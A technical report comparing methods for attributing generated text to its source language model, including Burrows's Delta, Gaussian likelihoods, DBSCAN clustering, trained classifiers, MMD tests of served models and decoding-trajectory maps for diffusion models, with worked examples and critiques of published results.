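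In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) applied Burrows's Delta and cosine delta to eleven datasets of Russian diary text. These included real diaries, imitations that GPT-3.5 and three other chat models wrote from examples, and imitations by fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B. On single words, Burrows's Delta reached an ARI of 0.53 and cosine delta reached only 0.12, the reverse of their ranking on novels. Cosine delta reached 0.70 on three-word sequences, compared with 0.28 for a trained classifier.

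The scores suggest that the trigrams mattered more than cosine distance, although the title credits the combination. With cosine distance, switching from single words to trigrams raised the score from 0.12 to 0.70, but replacing Burrows's Delta with cosine distance on single words lowered it. The published scores do not include Burrows's Delta on trigrams, so cosine distance may have contributed nothing.

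These results also fall far short of showing that a single reply can be attributed. The models are old, the main task was to separate human diaries from imitations, and the researchers cut each dataset to 6,000 tokens, which is far more text than most replies contain. In another test, they pooled all the text from each of 13 models into one data point per model. Related models were close together, which fits what McGovern and colleagues found about model families.

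### When a distance is also a likelihood

Delta is a distance measure, but it also has a probabilistic interpretation. In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (2006), Stein and Argamon showed that choosing the author with the smallest Delta amounts to choosing the most probable author if word frequencies vary independently and each follows a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak, around the author's average. If the cur​ve is a Gaussian (the ordinary bell curve) instead, the matching distance is Euclidean.

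The Gaussian case is easy to derive. Suppose feature *i* has mean μₖᵢ and variance σₖᵢ² in the reference outputs of candidate *k*. A Gaussian with these values gives a text's feature *x*ᵢ the density

exp(−(*x*ᵢ − μₖᵢ)² / 2σₖᵢ²) / √(2πσₖᵢ²)

If the features are independent, their densities multiply and the logarithms add up:

ℓₖ(*x*) = −½ Σᵢ [ (*x*ᵢ − μₖᵢ)² / σₖᵢ² + log(2πσₖᵢ²) ]

The squared part is the distance from the text to the candidate's centroid, with each feature divided by its variance. The logarithm is a normalising term that does not depend on the text. If all candidates have the same variances, this term is the same for all of them and drops out, so the most likely candidate is the nearest by weighted distance. If all features also have the same variance, the rule reduces to choosing the nearest centroid by Euclidean distance.

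The normalising term, log σ², matters when one candidate is more variable than another. Suppose A's outputs average 10 commas per page with a standard deviation of 1, B's average 14 with a standard deviation of 4, and the text has 11. The weighted squared distance is 1 for A and 9/16 ≈ 0.56 for B. The text is much closer to A's average, but dividing by B's large variance makes B's weighted distance smaller, so distance alone favours B. Adding log σ², which is 0 for A and 2.77 for B, reverses the result and makes A about three times as likely as B.

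Li and colleagues fit one such Gaussian to every combination of step and position in a decoding trajectory. As they describe, the method compares log-likelihoods, but these measure how probable the features are under the fitted Gaussians, not the probability a language model assigns to the tokens. The method also assumes the features are independent, so when two features rise and fall together, it counts their shared evidence twice.

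The connection runs in the other direction too. In the three-token example, let *f* be the token frequencies in a text and *p* a model's probabilities. The log-likelihood per token is then

Σᵢ *f*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ = −*H*(*f*) − KL divergence of *f* from *p*

The entropy *H*(*f*) is the same for every candidate, so comparing likelihoods selects the model whose probabilities are closest to the text's frequencies in KL divergence. This is a nearest-profile rule with a different measure of distance. In a real language model, however, the probabilities change with every preceding word, so no single table of frequencies can represent them. In practice, the two approaches differ mostly because the likelihood comparison uses this context, and only partly because of the formula.

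### Clustering with DBSCAN

Clustering groups texts by similarity without using any information about who wrote them. DBSCAN, a 1996 algorithm that Schubert, Sander and colleagues still recommend in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited*, defines a cluster as a region where texts are densely packed. The user sets a radius ε and a minimum number of texts *m*, and the algorithm applies these rules:

- A text is a core point if at least *m* texts, including itself, lie within ε of it.
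- Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, so a chain of them can form a cluster of any shape.
- Any other text within ε of a core point joins that point's cluster.
- The remaining texts are noise.

For example, eight texts might have the values 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 9.0 on a single feature. With ε = 0.5 and *m* = 3, DBSCAN finds one cluster from 1.0 to 1.6 and another from 4.0 to 4.4, and it treats 9.0 as noise. It does not need to be given the number of clusters. However, an investigator still needs some texts of known source in a cluster to identify which model the cluster represents. Li and colleagues, who set ε to 0.8 and *m* to 20, assign labels after clustering, according to how close a text lies to each cluster.

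Adding five texts at 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 makes every gap between 1.0 and 4.4 smaller than ε. Each new text is a core point, so the two clusters merge into one. The same thing happens when two candidate models write similarly, because their texts overlap and leave no sparse region between them, which DBSCAN needs to form separate clusters.

A method with labels can still succeed in that situation. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve for each of two equally common candidates, with the same spread and with centres two standard deviations apart. Assigning each text to the nearest centroid is right 84% of the time. But the two curves add up to a single hump, so the density does not show that there are two sources. Clustering stayed close to chance in most of Li and colleagues' tests on closely related models, which is unsurprising given this kind of overlap.

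Shrinking ε breaks the bridge between clusters, but it also breaks up the real clusters. With many features, distances between texts become more alike, which makes a good value of ε hard to find. Clustering is most useful when there are no reference outputs, for instance to check whether a batch of suspicious reviews falls into several groups. Even then, the groups may reflect topic or length, and someone has to read the texts to find out.

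### Trained classifiers as learned distances

A trained classifier seems quite different from a nearest-centroid rule, but the two are close relatives. The squared distance from a text *x* to a centroid μₖ expands to

‖*x*‖² − 2μₖ·*x* + ‖μₖ‖²

The term ‖*x*‖² is the same for every candidate, so the nearest centroid is the one with the highest value of μₖ·*x* − ½‖μₖ‖². This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the centroid rule is a linear classifier. Its weights come from averages, whereas a classifier trained on labelled texts uses weights chosen to make the fewest errors on them. The trained classifier can therefore ignore a feature that varies a lot but does not help to separate the candidates.

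Fine-tuning a neural encoder changes the vectors themselves. Contrastive training moves the vectors of two texts together if they share a source and apart if they don't, after which a simple distance rule is enough. Training an ordinary classifier can have a similar effect. In *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on texts from 20 models and found that its internal representations of texts from the same model moved closer together, while those of texts from different models moved apart. A contrastive encoder called DeTeCtive and an ordinary classifier that followed Sun and colleagues' design were among the classifiers that passed 99% in the tests by Ko and colleagues.

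Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each model to the same set of prompts, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They added an output for each candidate model to LLM2vec, which turns text into embeddings, and fine-tuned it to identify which model wrote a response. Accuracy was 97.1% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, compared with 20% for guessing. It fell to 59.8% on four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but the experiments show unusually well what a classifier picks up.

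To find out, they altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with all other text masked | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Classifiers keep most of their accuracy when the input preserves little more than word choice. A linear classifier using the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. Characteristic phrases included "certainly" and "such as" for GPT-4o and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. A large neural network given shuffled words scored only a few points higher than the linear classifier. The network's accuracy was about eight points higher on the full text than on shuffled words.

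Some of these clues are easily lost. Formatting disappears when someone pastes a reply into a plain-text form, and openings are easy to delete, although the first token alone gave an accuracy of around 50%. On four open models, instructions to write plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and instructions to keep to 100 words lowered it to 93.0%.

The classifier is also closed-set, meaning it can only attribute a text to a model it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then tested the classifier on Grok's responses, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT. Learning a better distance between known models evidently does not enable a classifier to recognise text from an unknown one.

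### Distances between sets of outputs

An investigator with many outputs from one unknown source can compare the whole set with a candidate model's reference outputs. Averaging the set reduces noise, and the mean of 100 similar texts is typically ten times closer to the source's true centroid than a single text is. The investigator can therefore detect much smaller differences between models.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use this to check whether a commercial interface really serves the model it advertises. They send the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the two sets. In their preferred version, the features record which token stands at each position. The similarity of two outputs is then the number of positions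 at which they have the same token, and the MMD follows from average similarities:

MMD = (average within set 1) + (average within set 2) − 2 × (average between the sets)

Suppose two outputs from the interface agree at 12 positions on average, two from the trusted copy agree at 10, and an output from one agrees with an output from the other at 9. The MMD is 12 + 10 − 2 × 9 = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, one can pool the outputs, repeatedly divide them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value of 4 or higher, the sources are judged to differ. This limits false alarms to about 5%, a guarantee that a margin between centroids does not provide.

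With 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time (the median across cases). It detected a swap for a different model every time, except between some Llama models, where the rate was about 75%. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

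A large distance does not show why the outputs differ. The Llama-3 8B that Perplexity served was 0.03 from the published model, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but this does not mean that Perplexity had substituted another company's model. Its outputs looked less varied than the reference outputs, which a different decoding setting could also explain.

The test checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, which is a narrower question than attribution. It also needs repeated outputs to known prompts, so it can't be used on a single anonymous essay. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed measurably from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a model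 is genuine, since the test covers only the prompts that someone tried.

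## Which approach does better when both score the same outputs?

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in October 2025, on two open diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. They recorded every decoding step of the models' responses and scored the same records with perplexity and nine other methods. Those nine paired each of three kinds of information with each of three scoring rules, so the effects of the information and the rule can be measured separately. Distance rules had a higher AUC than perplexity in every test. However, the perplexity score was a single number per response, not a likelihood comparison, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest confidence-based method.

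### The models and the scenarios

Every test in the main comparison asks which of two models produced a response. The pairs come from three scenarios:

- **Different models:** LLaDA-8B-Instruct against Dream-7B-Instruct. These two decode so differently that Li and colleagues thought the task too easy, so they first fine-tuned both on the same data with the same settings.
- **Independent runs:** two copies of one model, fine-tuned separately from the same checkpoint, again with the same data and settings.
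- **Checkpoints:** two saved states of a single fine-tuning run, from different epochs (passes through the training data).

Each scenario was run on both GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and CodeAlpaca-20K, a set of about 20,000 programming tasks. The models were fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 70% of each dataset, and the remaining 30% supplied the prompts for attribution. In the main comparison, each response was 32 tokens long.

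At each decoding step, LLaDA predicts a token for every masked position, keeps its most confident predictions and masks the others again (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Diffusion Models*). It can do this over the whole response at once or complete one block before starting the next. Nie, Zhu and colleagues call the block version "semi-autoregressive". Li and colleagues call it "semi-supervised", although it involves no supervision, and used it for their main results, with two blocks of 16 tokens.

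Keeping the decoding strategy the same within each pair removed a serious complication, because *DistDNA* (2026) found that changing decoding settings can alter a model's behaviour about as much as switching to another checkpoint.

### From confidences to a decoding map

Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to the token at a given position. A diffusion model rereads the whole sequence at every step, so its confidence in a token keeps changing after it has placed that token. Li and colleagues extracted three kinds of information from this record:

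- **Confidence** covers every position at every step, including positions that are still masked.
- **Filtered confidence** covers only the positions the model has already filled.
- **The Directed Decoding Map** replaces the confidences with codes for whether they rose or fell.

Suppose a model writes "Tom has 12 apples" in four steps, one word per step, starting with "12". Its filtered confidences might be:

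| Step | Tom | has | 12 | apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | masked | masked | 0.80 | masked |
| 2 | 0.70 | masked | 0.85 | masked |
| 3 | 0.65 | masked | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The first row of the map is all zeros, and masked positions are zero in every row. From the second step on, a word that was already there gets 2 if the model's confidence in it rose and −2 if it fell. A new word gets 0.5 if it only raised the model's confidence in the earlier words, −0.5 if it only lowered it, and 10 if it raised confidence in some and lowered it in others.

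At step 2 the model adds "Tom", and its confidence in "12" rises from 0.80 to 0.85, so "Tom" gets 0.5 and "12" gets 2. At step 3 it adds "apples". Its confidence in "12" rises again but its confidence in "Tom" falls, so "apples" gets 10, "12" gets 2 and "Tom" gets −2. At step 4 it adds "has", and its confidence in all three earlier words falls, so "has" gets −0.5 and the others get −2.

| Step | Tom | has | 12 | apples |
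|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |

The map keeps the order in which the model filled the positions and the direction of each change, but discards the size of the change. A rise from 0.80 to 0.81 gets the same code as a rise from 0.80 to 0.99.

The map can be computed from the filtered confidences, so it adds no information. If it improves a score, it must be because a simple scoring rule can use the codes better than the raw confidences. Li and colleagues argue that each new token shifts the confidence in many others, so the raw confidences are highly redundant and obscure how the tokens depend on one another.

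### The four scores

Perplexity reduces the record to one number, while the other three scores use the whole grid of steps and positions. If the model fills one position per step, the grid for a 32-token response has 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells.

Of the three scores described in the previous section, clustering applies DBSCAN to the grids, and distance picks the candidate with the nearest centroid. The third, Gaussian-Trajectory Attribution (the Gaussian score below), picks the candidate whose fitted bell curves, one per cell, make the grid most likely.

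Most of these combinations use both confidence information and distance-based rules, so the study can't be treated as a comparison between a purely confidence-based method and a purely distance-based one.

### Results across the three scenarios

The table shows the AUC in percent, where guessing gives 50. It leaves out filtered confidence, which usually scored close to plain confidence under the same rule.

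| Score | Information | Different models: GSM8K | Different models: CodeAlpaca | Independent runs: GSM8K | Independent runs: CodeAlpaca | Checkpoints: GSM8K | Checkpoints: CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | one average | 69.5 | 69.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 40.9 |
| Clustering | confidence | 70.7 | 70.1 | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| Clustering | map | 97.3 | 97.8 | 61.2 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
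| Distance | confidence | 99.4 | 89.8 | 68.3 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| Distance | map | 99.9 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 58.7 | 65.8 | 59.5 |
| Gaussian | confidence | 99.4 | 96.5 | 76.8 | 58.3 | 64.5 | 53.9 |
| Gaussian | map | 99.95 | 98.9 | 81.8 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 62.6 |

With different models on GSM8K, distance on plain confidences reaches 99.4, while perplexity reaches 69.5. Both start from the model's confidences, so perplexity evidently loses much of the signal by averaging them into one number. Distance on filtered confidences does slightly better, at 99.85, so the extra detail about masked positions does not explain the gap.

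Averaging over tokens can hide differences between models. Suppose one model typically gives its first token a probability of 0.9 and its second 0.4, and another model does the reverse. Both have a perplexity of about 1.67, because the product of the two probabilities is the same. But the vectors (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) are 0.71 apart, so a distance rule can separate the models easily.

This result partly contradicts the abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version, where Li and colleagues call per-step confidence "ineffective". That description is fair for clustering and for most of the tests on closely related models, but it is wrong for different models, where plain confidences are nearly sufficient on GSM8K and still reach 96.5 on CodeAlpaca with the Gaussian score.

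The independent runs leave more room for improvement, so they are better for separating the effect of the information from that of the rule. On GSM8K, distance on confidences scores 68.3. Replacing the confidences with the map adds 11.2 points, and replacing the distance with the Gaussian score adds 8.5. Doing both adds 13.4, less than the 19.7 points the separate gains add up to. The two changes therefore seem to recover partly the same signal, perhaps because both limit the influence of large but uninformative swings in confidence. On CodeAlpaca, however, the combined gain of 10.1 points is more than the sum of the separate gains, 3.8 and 3.3.

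Clustering performance depends almost entirely on the map. With different models, using the map instead of raw confidences raises the clustering AUC from about 70 to more than 97 on both datasets. DBSCAN needs a sparse region between groups, and the map's codes apparently create one where the raw confidences overlap.

How it managed this is hard to reconstruct, however. Li and colleagues set DBSCAN's radius to 0.8, but a single word whose confidence rose in one response and fell in another would put the two maps 4 apart, so almost no response would have a neighbour. They presumably rescaled the features first, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

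For checkpoints, the ranking of the best methods is uncertain. On GSM8K, the Gaussian score on the map leads distance on the map by 1.1 points, but with about 2,200 responses per model, the sampling error of a single AUC is almost one point. Li and colleagues also tried five combinations of response length and block size. The choice made little difference for different models, but for independent runs and checkpoints it changed the AUC by up to ten points, in no consistent direction. That is several times larger than the lead of their scoring rule over plain distance, though they describe the influence as small.

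The table of results also seems to contain an error. For independent runs on CodeAlpaca, all four figures for the Gaussian score on filtered confidences exactly match those for distance on plain confidences. Someone probably copied the row by mistake, so the true figures for that combination are unknown.

### Results when false accusations must be rare

The Gaussian score on the map has the highest AUC in every column, but this doesn't make it the best choice for an accusation. The next table gives the percentage of true cases that each rule caught when it used the map.

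| Scenario and dataset | Distance, 5% false positives | Gaussian, 5% false positives | Distance, 1% false positives | Gaussian, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, GSM8K | 99.96 | 99.96 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| Different models, CodeAlpaca | 85.0 | 98.2 | 64.2 | 92.0 |
| Independent runs, GSM8K | 33.1 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Independent runs, CodeAlpaca | 10.7 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
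| Checkpoints, GSM8K | 8.6 | 14.5 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Checkpoints, CodeAlpaca | 11.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

For independent runs on GSM8K, the Gaussian score detects more true cases than plain distance at a 5% false positive rate, but at 1% it detects only 3.8% of them, compared with 19.2% for plain distance. Both methods use the same maps, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. A 1% rate allows only about 22 of the roughly 2,200 responses from the other model to exceed the threshold, so a few dozen extreme scores among them are enough to push the threshold above nearly all the true cases.

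The Gaussian score can easily produce such extremes, because the map's cells take only a handful of values and a bell curve fits them badly. If a cell is 2 in 999 of 1,000 reference outputs and −2 in the other one, its variance is about 0.016. A new response with −2 in that cell then loses 4² / (2 × 0.016) = 500 from its log-likelihood. Counting how often each value occurs would instead give −2 a probability of 1 in 1,000, a loss of about 7. Under the Gaussian score, a single unusual cell can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. With plain distance, the same cell adds at most 16 to the squared total.

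This may have caused the drop to 3.8%, but that is a guess, since Li and colleagues don't examine the responses that scored highest by mistake. Replacing the bell curves with counts, or capping each cell's contribution, would be an easy way to check.

For checkpoints, every rule on the map misses more than 95% of true cases at a 1% false positive rate, even one with an AUC of 66.9.

### How fair was the comparison?

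Li and colleagues define perplexity as an average over the token probabilities of the response, and they don't describe having either candidate model score the other's responses. Each response apparently has a single perplexity, computed from the probabilities logged during its generation, and a threshold on that number is used to choose between the two models. The three-token example earlier in this report showed that such a threshold can fail completely when a likelihood comparison succeeds. The experiment doesn't include a method like ATLAS, with which Ko and colleagues score a text under every candidate source.

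Perplexity's AUC on CodeAlpaca also understates how well it can separate the models. An AUC of 41.7 is below chance, and with about 6,000 responses per model, random variation would move it by only about half a point, so perplexity does contain a signal, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the rule, so that high perplexity counts for the model that low perplexity counted for before, raises the AUC from 41.7 to 58.3 for independent runs and from 40.9 to 59.1 for checkpoints. Distance on the map reaches 58.7 and 59.5. An investigator with some reference outputs, which the distance rule needs anyway, could have learned the right direction from them and closed most of the gap. On GSM8K, reversal wouldn't help, because perplexity is near chance in both scenarios.

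Low perplexity can also point to different models on different tasks. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, Tarım and Onan (2025) had LLaDA and the older left-to-right model LLaMA 7B rephrase 500 scientific abstracts and write abstracts from the titles alone. They measured the perplexity of the results under GPT-2. LLaMA averaged 18.4 and LLaDA 44.6 on the rephrased abstracts, but LLaMA averaged 25.3 and LLaDA 17.3 on those written from titles. A rule that attributes low-perplexity texts to LLaMA would work on the first task and mostly fail on the second.

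A real likelihood comparison is possible for diffusion models, but only approximately. Nie and colleagues estimate a bound on a text's likelihood as follows:

1. Choose a number *l* at random between 1 and the text's length *L*.
2. Mask *l* randomly chosen tokens and have the model predict them.
3. Add up the negative log-probabilities of the correct tokens and multiply the sum by *L*/*l*.
4. Repeat many times and take the average.

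Suppose a text has four tokens. In one round, the procedure masks two of them, and the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. That is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, which the procedure multiplies by 4/2 to get 6. In another round, it masks one token and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. That is 1 bit, which it multiplies by 4/1 to get 4. The average of the two rounds is 5 bits. With enough rounds, the average settles at or above the true number of bits. An investigator could compute this average under both candidate models and choose the model with the lower one.

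The result is only a bound, so the method could pick the wrong candidate if that candidate's bound is closer to its true value. The method also requires the weights of both models. But it works on the finished text without a record of the decoding, which makes it the most useful comparison missing from the study.

Some indirect evidence suggests that comparing perplexities under two models would do much better than using a single perplexity. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tests whether a text was part of the data used to fine-tune LLaDA or Dream. Its method had an average AUC of 60.9% on LLaDA and 63.8% on Dream when it used only the fine-tuned model's predictions. The figures rose to 90.2% and 94.2% when it compared those predictions with the ones from the checkpoint before fine-tuning. Recognising training data is a different task from attribution, and memorisation may make it easier. Still,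 the base models are the same, and most of the improvement over chance came from the comparison with a second model.

Another problem, which may favour the distance and Gaussian scores, is that the test outputs and reference outputs may come from the same prompts. Nearly all the published true positive rates on GSM8K correspond to whole numbers out of 2,242, which is 30% of the dataset's 7,473 training problems. The tests therefore seem to have used every prompt that Li and colleagues set aside for attribution. They say the reference outputs came from that same set and mention no further split.

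If the same responses served both purposes, each one pulled its own model's average slightly towards itself, so even two identical models would look distinguishable. The effect would hardly matter for different models, because the gap between them is enormous, but it could explain part of an AUC in the sixties. It would be weaker on CodeAlpaca, which has almost three times as many prompts, and the AUCs for independent runs and checkpoints are lower there. The tasks also differ, so this pattern only justifies rerunning the test with separate prompts.

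### Which parts of the map matter

Li and colleagues tested what the map contributes by setting its codes to zero, one or two kinds at a time. The codes for words already in place (2 and −2) mattered most, followed by those for a purely positive or negative effect (0.5 and −0.5). Removing both pairs, which leaves only the 10s, drastically reduced performance.

They conclude that the history of each token's confidence is the most informative part. This may be partly because removing the cells for words already in place removes most of the map. If the model fills one position per step, a 32-token map has 496 of these cells and only 31 for new words. The exact values of the codes hardly matter. Varying the 10 between 5 and 15 gave AUCs with a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points, and varying the other codes changed the AUC by less than a point.

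Another experiment varied how much detail the Gaussian score keeps. The standard version fits a separate curve to each combination of step and position. Performance fell with one curve per position, which ignores when a change happened, and fell further with one curve per step, which ignores where it happened. This is the clearest evidence in the study that attribution depends on the detailed pattern of changes, and it is consistent with the poor result for perplexity, which ignores both when and where they happened.

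The map has a weakness that these experiments don't cover. A new token's code depends only on what happened to the earlier tokens, so all tokens placed in the same step get the same code. This is harmless when a model fills one position at a time. But according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026), Google's DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens and produces around 20 tokens per pass. A map of one such block would have about 13 rows, and a typical row would give about 20 new tokens the same code. Fast decoding is the main selling point of these models, so this loss of detail would be common.

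Li and colleagues also tested attribution among six candidates on GSM8K: a reference model, an independent run and another checkpoint for each of LLaDA and Dream. The Gaussian score on the map identified the correct source in most cases, and most errors confused models from the same family. This is expected from the paired tests, where LLaDA was easy to tell from Dream but two versions of LLaDA were hard to tell apart.

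### Short outputs and missing records

The evidence comes from two base models with seven or eight billion parameters and from responses of 32 or 64 tokens. Thirty-two tokens is roughly 25 English words, too few for many worked solutions to a maths problem. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) considered response lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens when tuning its model for benchmarks. Commercial models have also grown. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, the company's Mercury 3 is more than 40 times larger than its first diffusion model. Attribution might well become easier with longer responses, because they contain more evidence, but tests at 32 and 64 tokens can't show whether it does.

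The greater obstacle is access to the decoding trajectory, which a published text does not include. Computing the map also requires the model's confidence in each earlier token at every later step, and ordinary users don't see these values.

Li and colleagues therefore tested a variant without confidences, which fits the Gaussian curves using only the history of tokens visible at each step. They report that performance fell but remained "considerable", and they show the results only as a graph. This result suggests that decoding order is informative by itself.

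Some users can obtain this reduced record. Inception's API has a setting that streams the intermediate steps, and each update contains the full text as refined so far. A customer could save these updates and compare them with reference outputs.

That customer already knows which service produced the text, though, and a provider with full logs can record the checkpoint's name. The realistic use is checking a supplier's claim, for example whether a service that advertises one diffusion model has quietly switched to another. Someone who finds an anonymous text can use only the words, and the study provides no evidence that distance works better than a likelihood comparison in that case.

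## Can models trained or fine-tuned on the same data still be told apart?

Classifiers can tell apart models trained on the same data more often than chance, but rarely reliably enough to attribute a single text. A language model learns to imitate its training data, so its probabilities are roughly those of the data plus some error of its own. Suppose "cold" follows "The weather was" 50% of the time in a dataset, and one model trained on that dataset gives "cold" a probability of 0.51 while another gives it 0.48. The gap of 0.03 comes entirely from the models' errors. A third model, trained on data where the share is 35%, might give 0.36, and most of its distance from the other two comes from the difference in training data.

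When models share training data, the remaining differences between them come from the errors each makes in fitting that data. The size of these errors depends on the model's size, its training settings and randomness during training.

### Training from scratch on the same data

To test whether similar models can still be told apart, Suzuki and colleagues removed the differences between them one at a time. They began with six public models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2, Falcon, Pythia and Sarashina2. Each model received the first 50 characters of a web page and continued the text for up to 512 tokens. The researchers used two classifiers to identify the source model: a linear one that uses only the frequencies of words and word pieces, and DeBERTaV3, a neural network that processes the text in order.

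Some of the linear classifier's most useful features directly reflected the models' training data. It associated Mistral with Markdown headings, Qwen2 with a fragment of a Chinese character, and Sarashina2 with "XXXX", which often masks personal details such as phone numbers.

The researchers then trained their own models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with the same tokenizer. The models in the first group had 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Within each of the other groups, all models had one billion parameters and differed in only one training condition. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and weight decay keeps the weights small. The last column of the table rescales the full-text classifier's accuracy so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, which makes groups with different chance rates comparable.

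| What differs | Guessing | Word frequencies | Full text | Progress from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public models | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% | 82% |
| Model size | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Random seed | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Weight decay | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% | 15% |
| Starting weights only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 10% |

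The fall from 82% to 33% cannot be attributed to data alone, because the public models also differ in architecture and tokenizer. The learning-rate result also calls for some caution, because the model with the lowest rate scored worst on five of six benchmarks and the classifier may partly have detected a weaker model.

Model size and random seed seem to affect generated text in different ways. For the three seeds, word frequencies alone gave almost the same accuracy as the full text. For the three sizes, accuracy was 39.0% with word frequencies and 55.6% with the full text, so most of the signal was in how the models combined words. A distance-based method that uses only word frequencies should therefore lose most of the size signal but little of the seed signal.

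An accuracy of 46.1% is poor for a single text, but combining the classifier's answers over many texts from one source is more reliable. If its mistakes are independent and fall equally on the two wrong models, its most frequent answer over 100 texts is right about 98% of the time. At 39.9% accuracy, the classifier needs about 400 texts to be as reliable.

These figures are also a lower limit on how accurately the models can be told apart, because Suzuki and colleagues tested only trained classifiers. They had the weights of the models they trained, knew the prompts, and sampled from the unaltered probabilities. Under almost exactly these conditions, no method can beat a likelihood comparison on average. Such a comparison could be far more accurate than the classifiers. If two models diverged by just 0.01 bits per token, it would identify the right one for about 91% of 512-token texts. Nobody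 has reported the divergence between these models, so how much the classifiers missed is unknown.

### Data order, starting weights and longer training

The random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. When Suzuki and colleagues varied only the starting weights, full-text accuracy fell from 46.1% to 39.9%. When they varied only the data order, the word-frequency classifier did about as well as when both varied. Data order therefore seems to cause most of the seed's effect on word frequencies.

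The paper's figures don't support its suggestion that the starting weights have no effect on word frequencies. When only the starting weights varied, word frequencies still identified the source model with 38.0% accuracy. That is almost five points above chance, and random variation on 10,000 test texts is about half a point. A more serious uncertainty is that each figure comes from a single set of three models, and another three might have been easier or harder to tell apart.

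It is also unclear why order matters. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an early difference can grow. Alternatively, the model may be more sensitive to the data it saw last. Suzuki and colleagues mention both explanations but don't test them against each other.

Longer training makes the models more alike. In a further experiment, the researchers continued training to one trillion tokens and ran the classifier at six points, starting at 10 billion. Accuracy declined as training went on, whether the models differed only in data order or only in starting weights. One would expect this if each model's errors shrink as it learns the same distribution. A random seed is therefore a weak basis for attributing text from a thoroughly trained model. Competing developers hardly ever use identical data and settings, though, so their models have other differences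 that more training does not necessarily remove.

### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Fine-tuning can introduce new differences between models even when the data stay the same. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, changing only the order of the examples. After one pass through the data, the full-text classifier reached 40.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They also fine-tuned three models with different pretrained weights on the same examples in the same order. The classifier reached 40.8%, so the shared fine-tuning had not erased the differences between the starting models. The tests on diffusion language models in the previous section fit this pattern, since two runs on the same data were much harder to separate than two different models.

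Earlier studies gave each fine-tuned copy of a model different data, which ought to make the copies easier to tell apart. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Munir, Batool and colleagues (2021) first tried to tell apart four pretrained models, GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and BART. Their best classifier identified the source of 91% of short texts (up to 40 words) and 98% of long ones (over 100 words). They then fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on data from four Reddit communities, about relationships, technology, conspiracy theories and debate. The same type of classifier identified the right copy only 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

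A simpler classifier built on fixed word vectors did almost as well, at 56%, although it had done much worse on the pretrained models. Fixed word vectors capture subject matter well, so the copies may have differed more in vocabulary than in style. The errors also tended to involve communities with similar vocabularies. These models are very old, but the contrast between recognising a base model and recognising one of its copies still holds.

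Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq (2021) studied the problem at a much larger scale in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*. They collected comments from a Reddit forum where 108 bots talked to one another. Each bot was a small GPT-2 that the forum's operators had fine-tuned on 500,000 posts and comments from a different community. The researchers trained classifiers on 800 comments per bot, using at most 75 tokens of each comment. The prompts were often comments by other bots, so the candidate models did not respond to a shared set of prompts.

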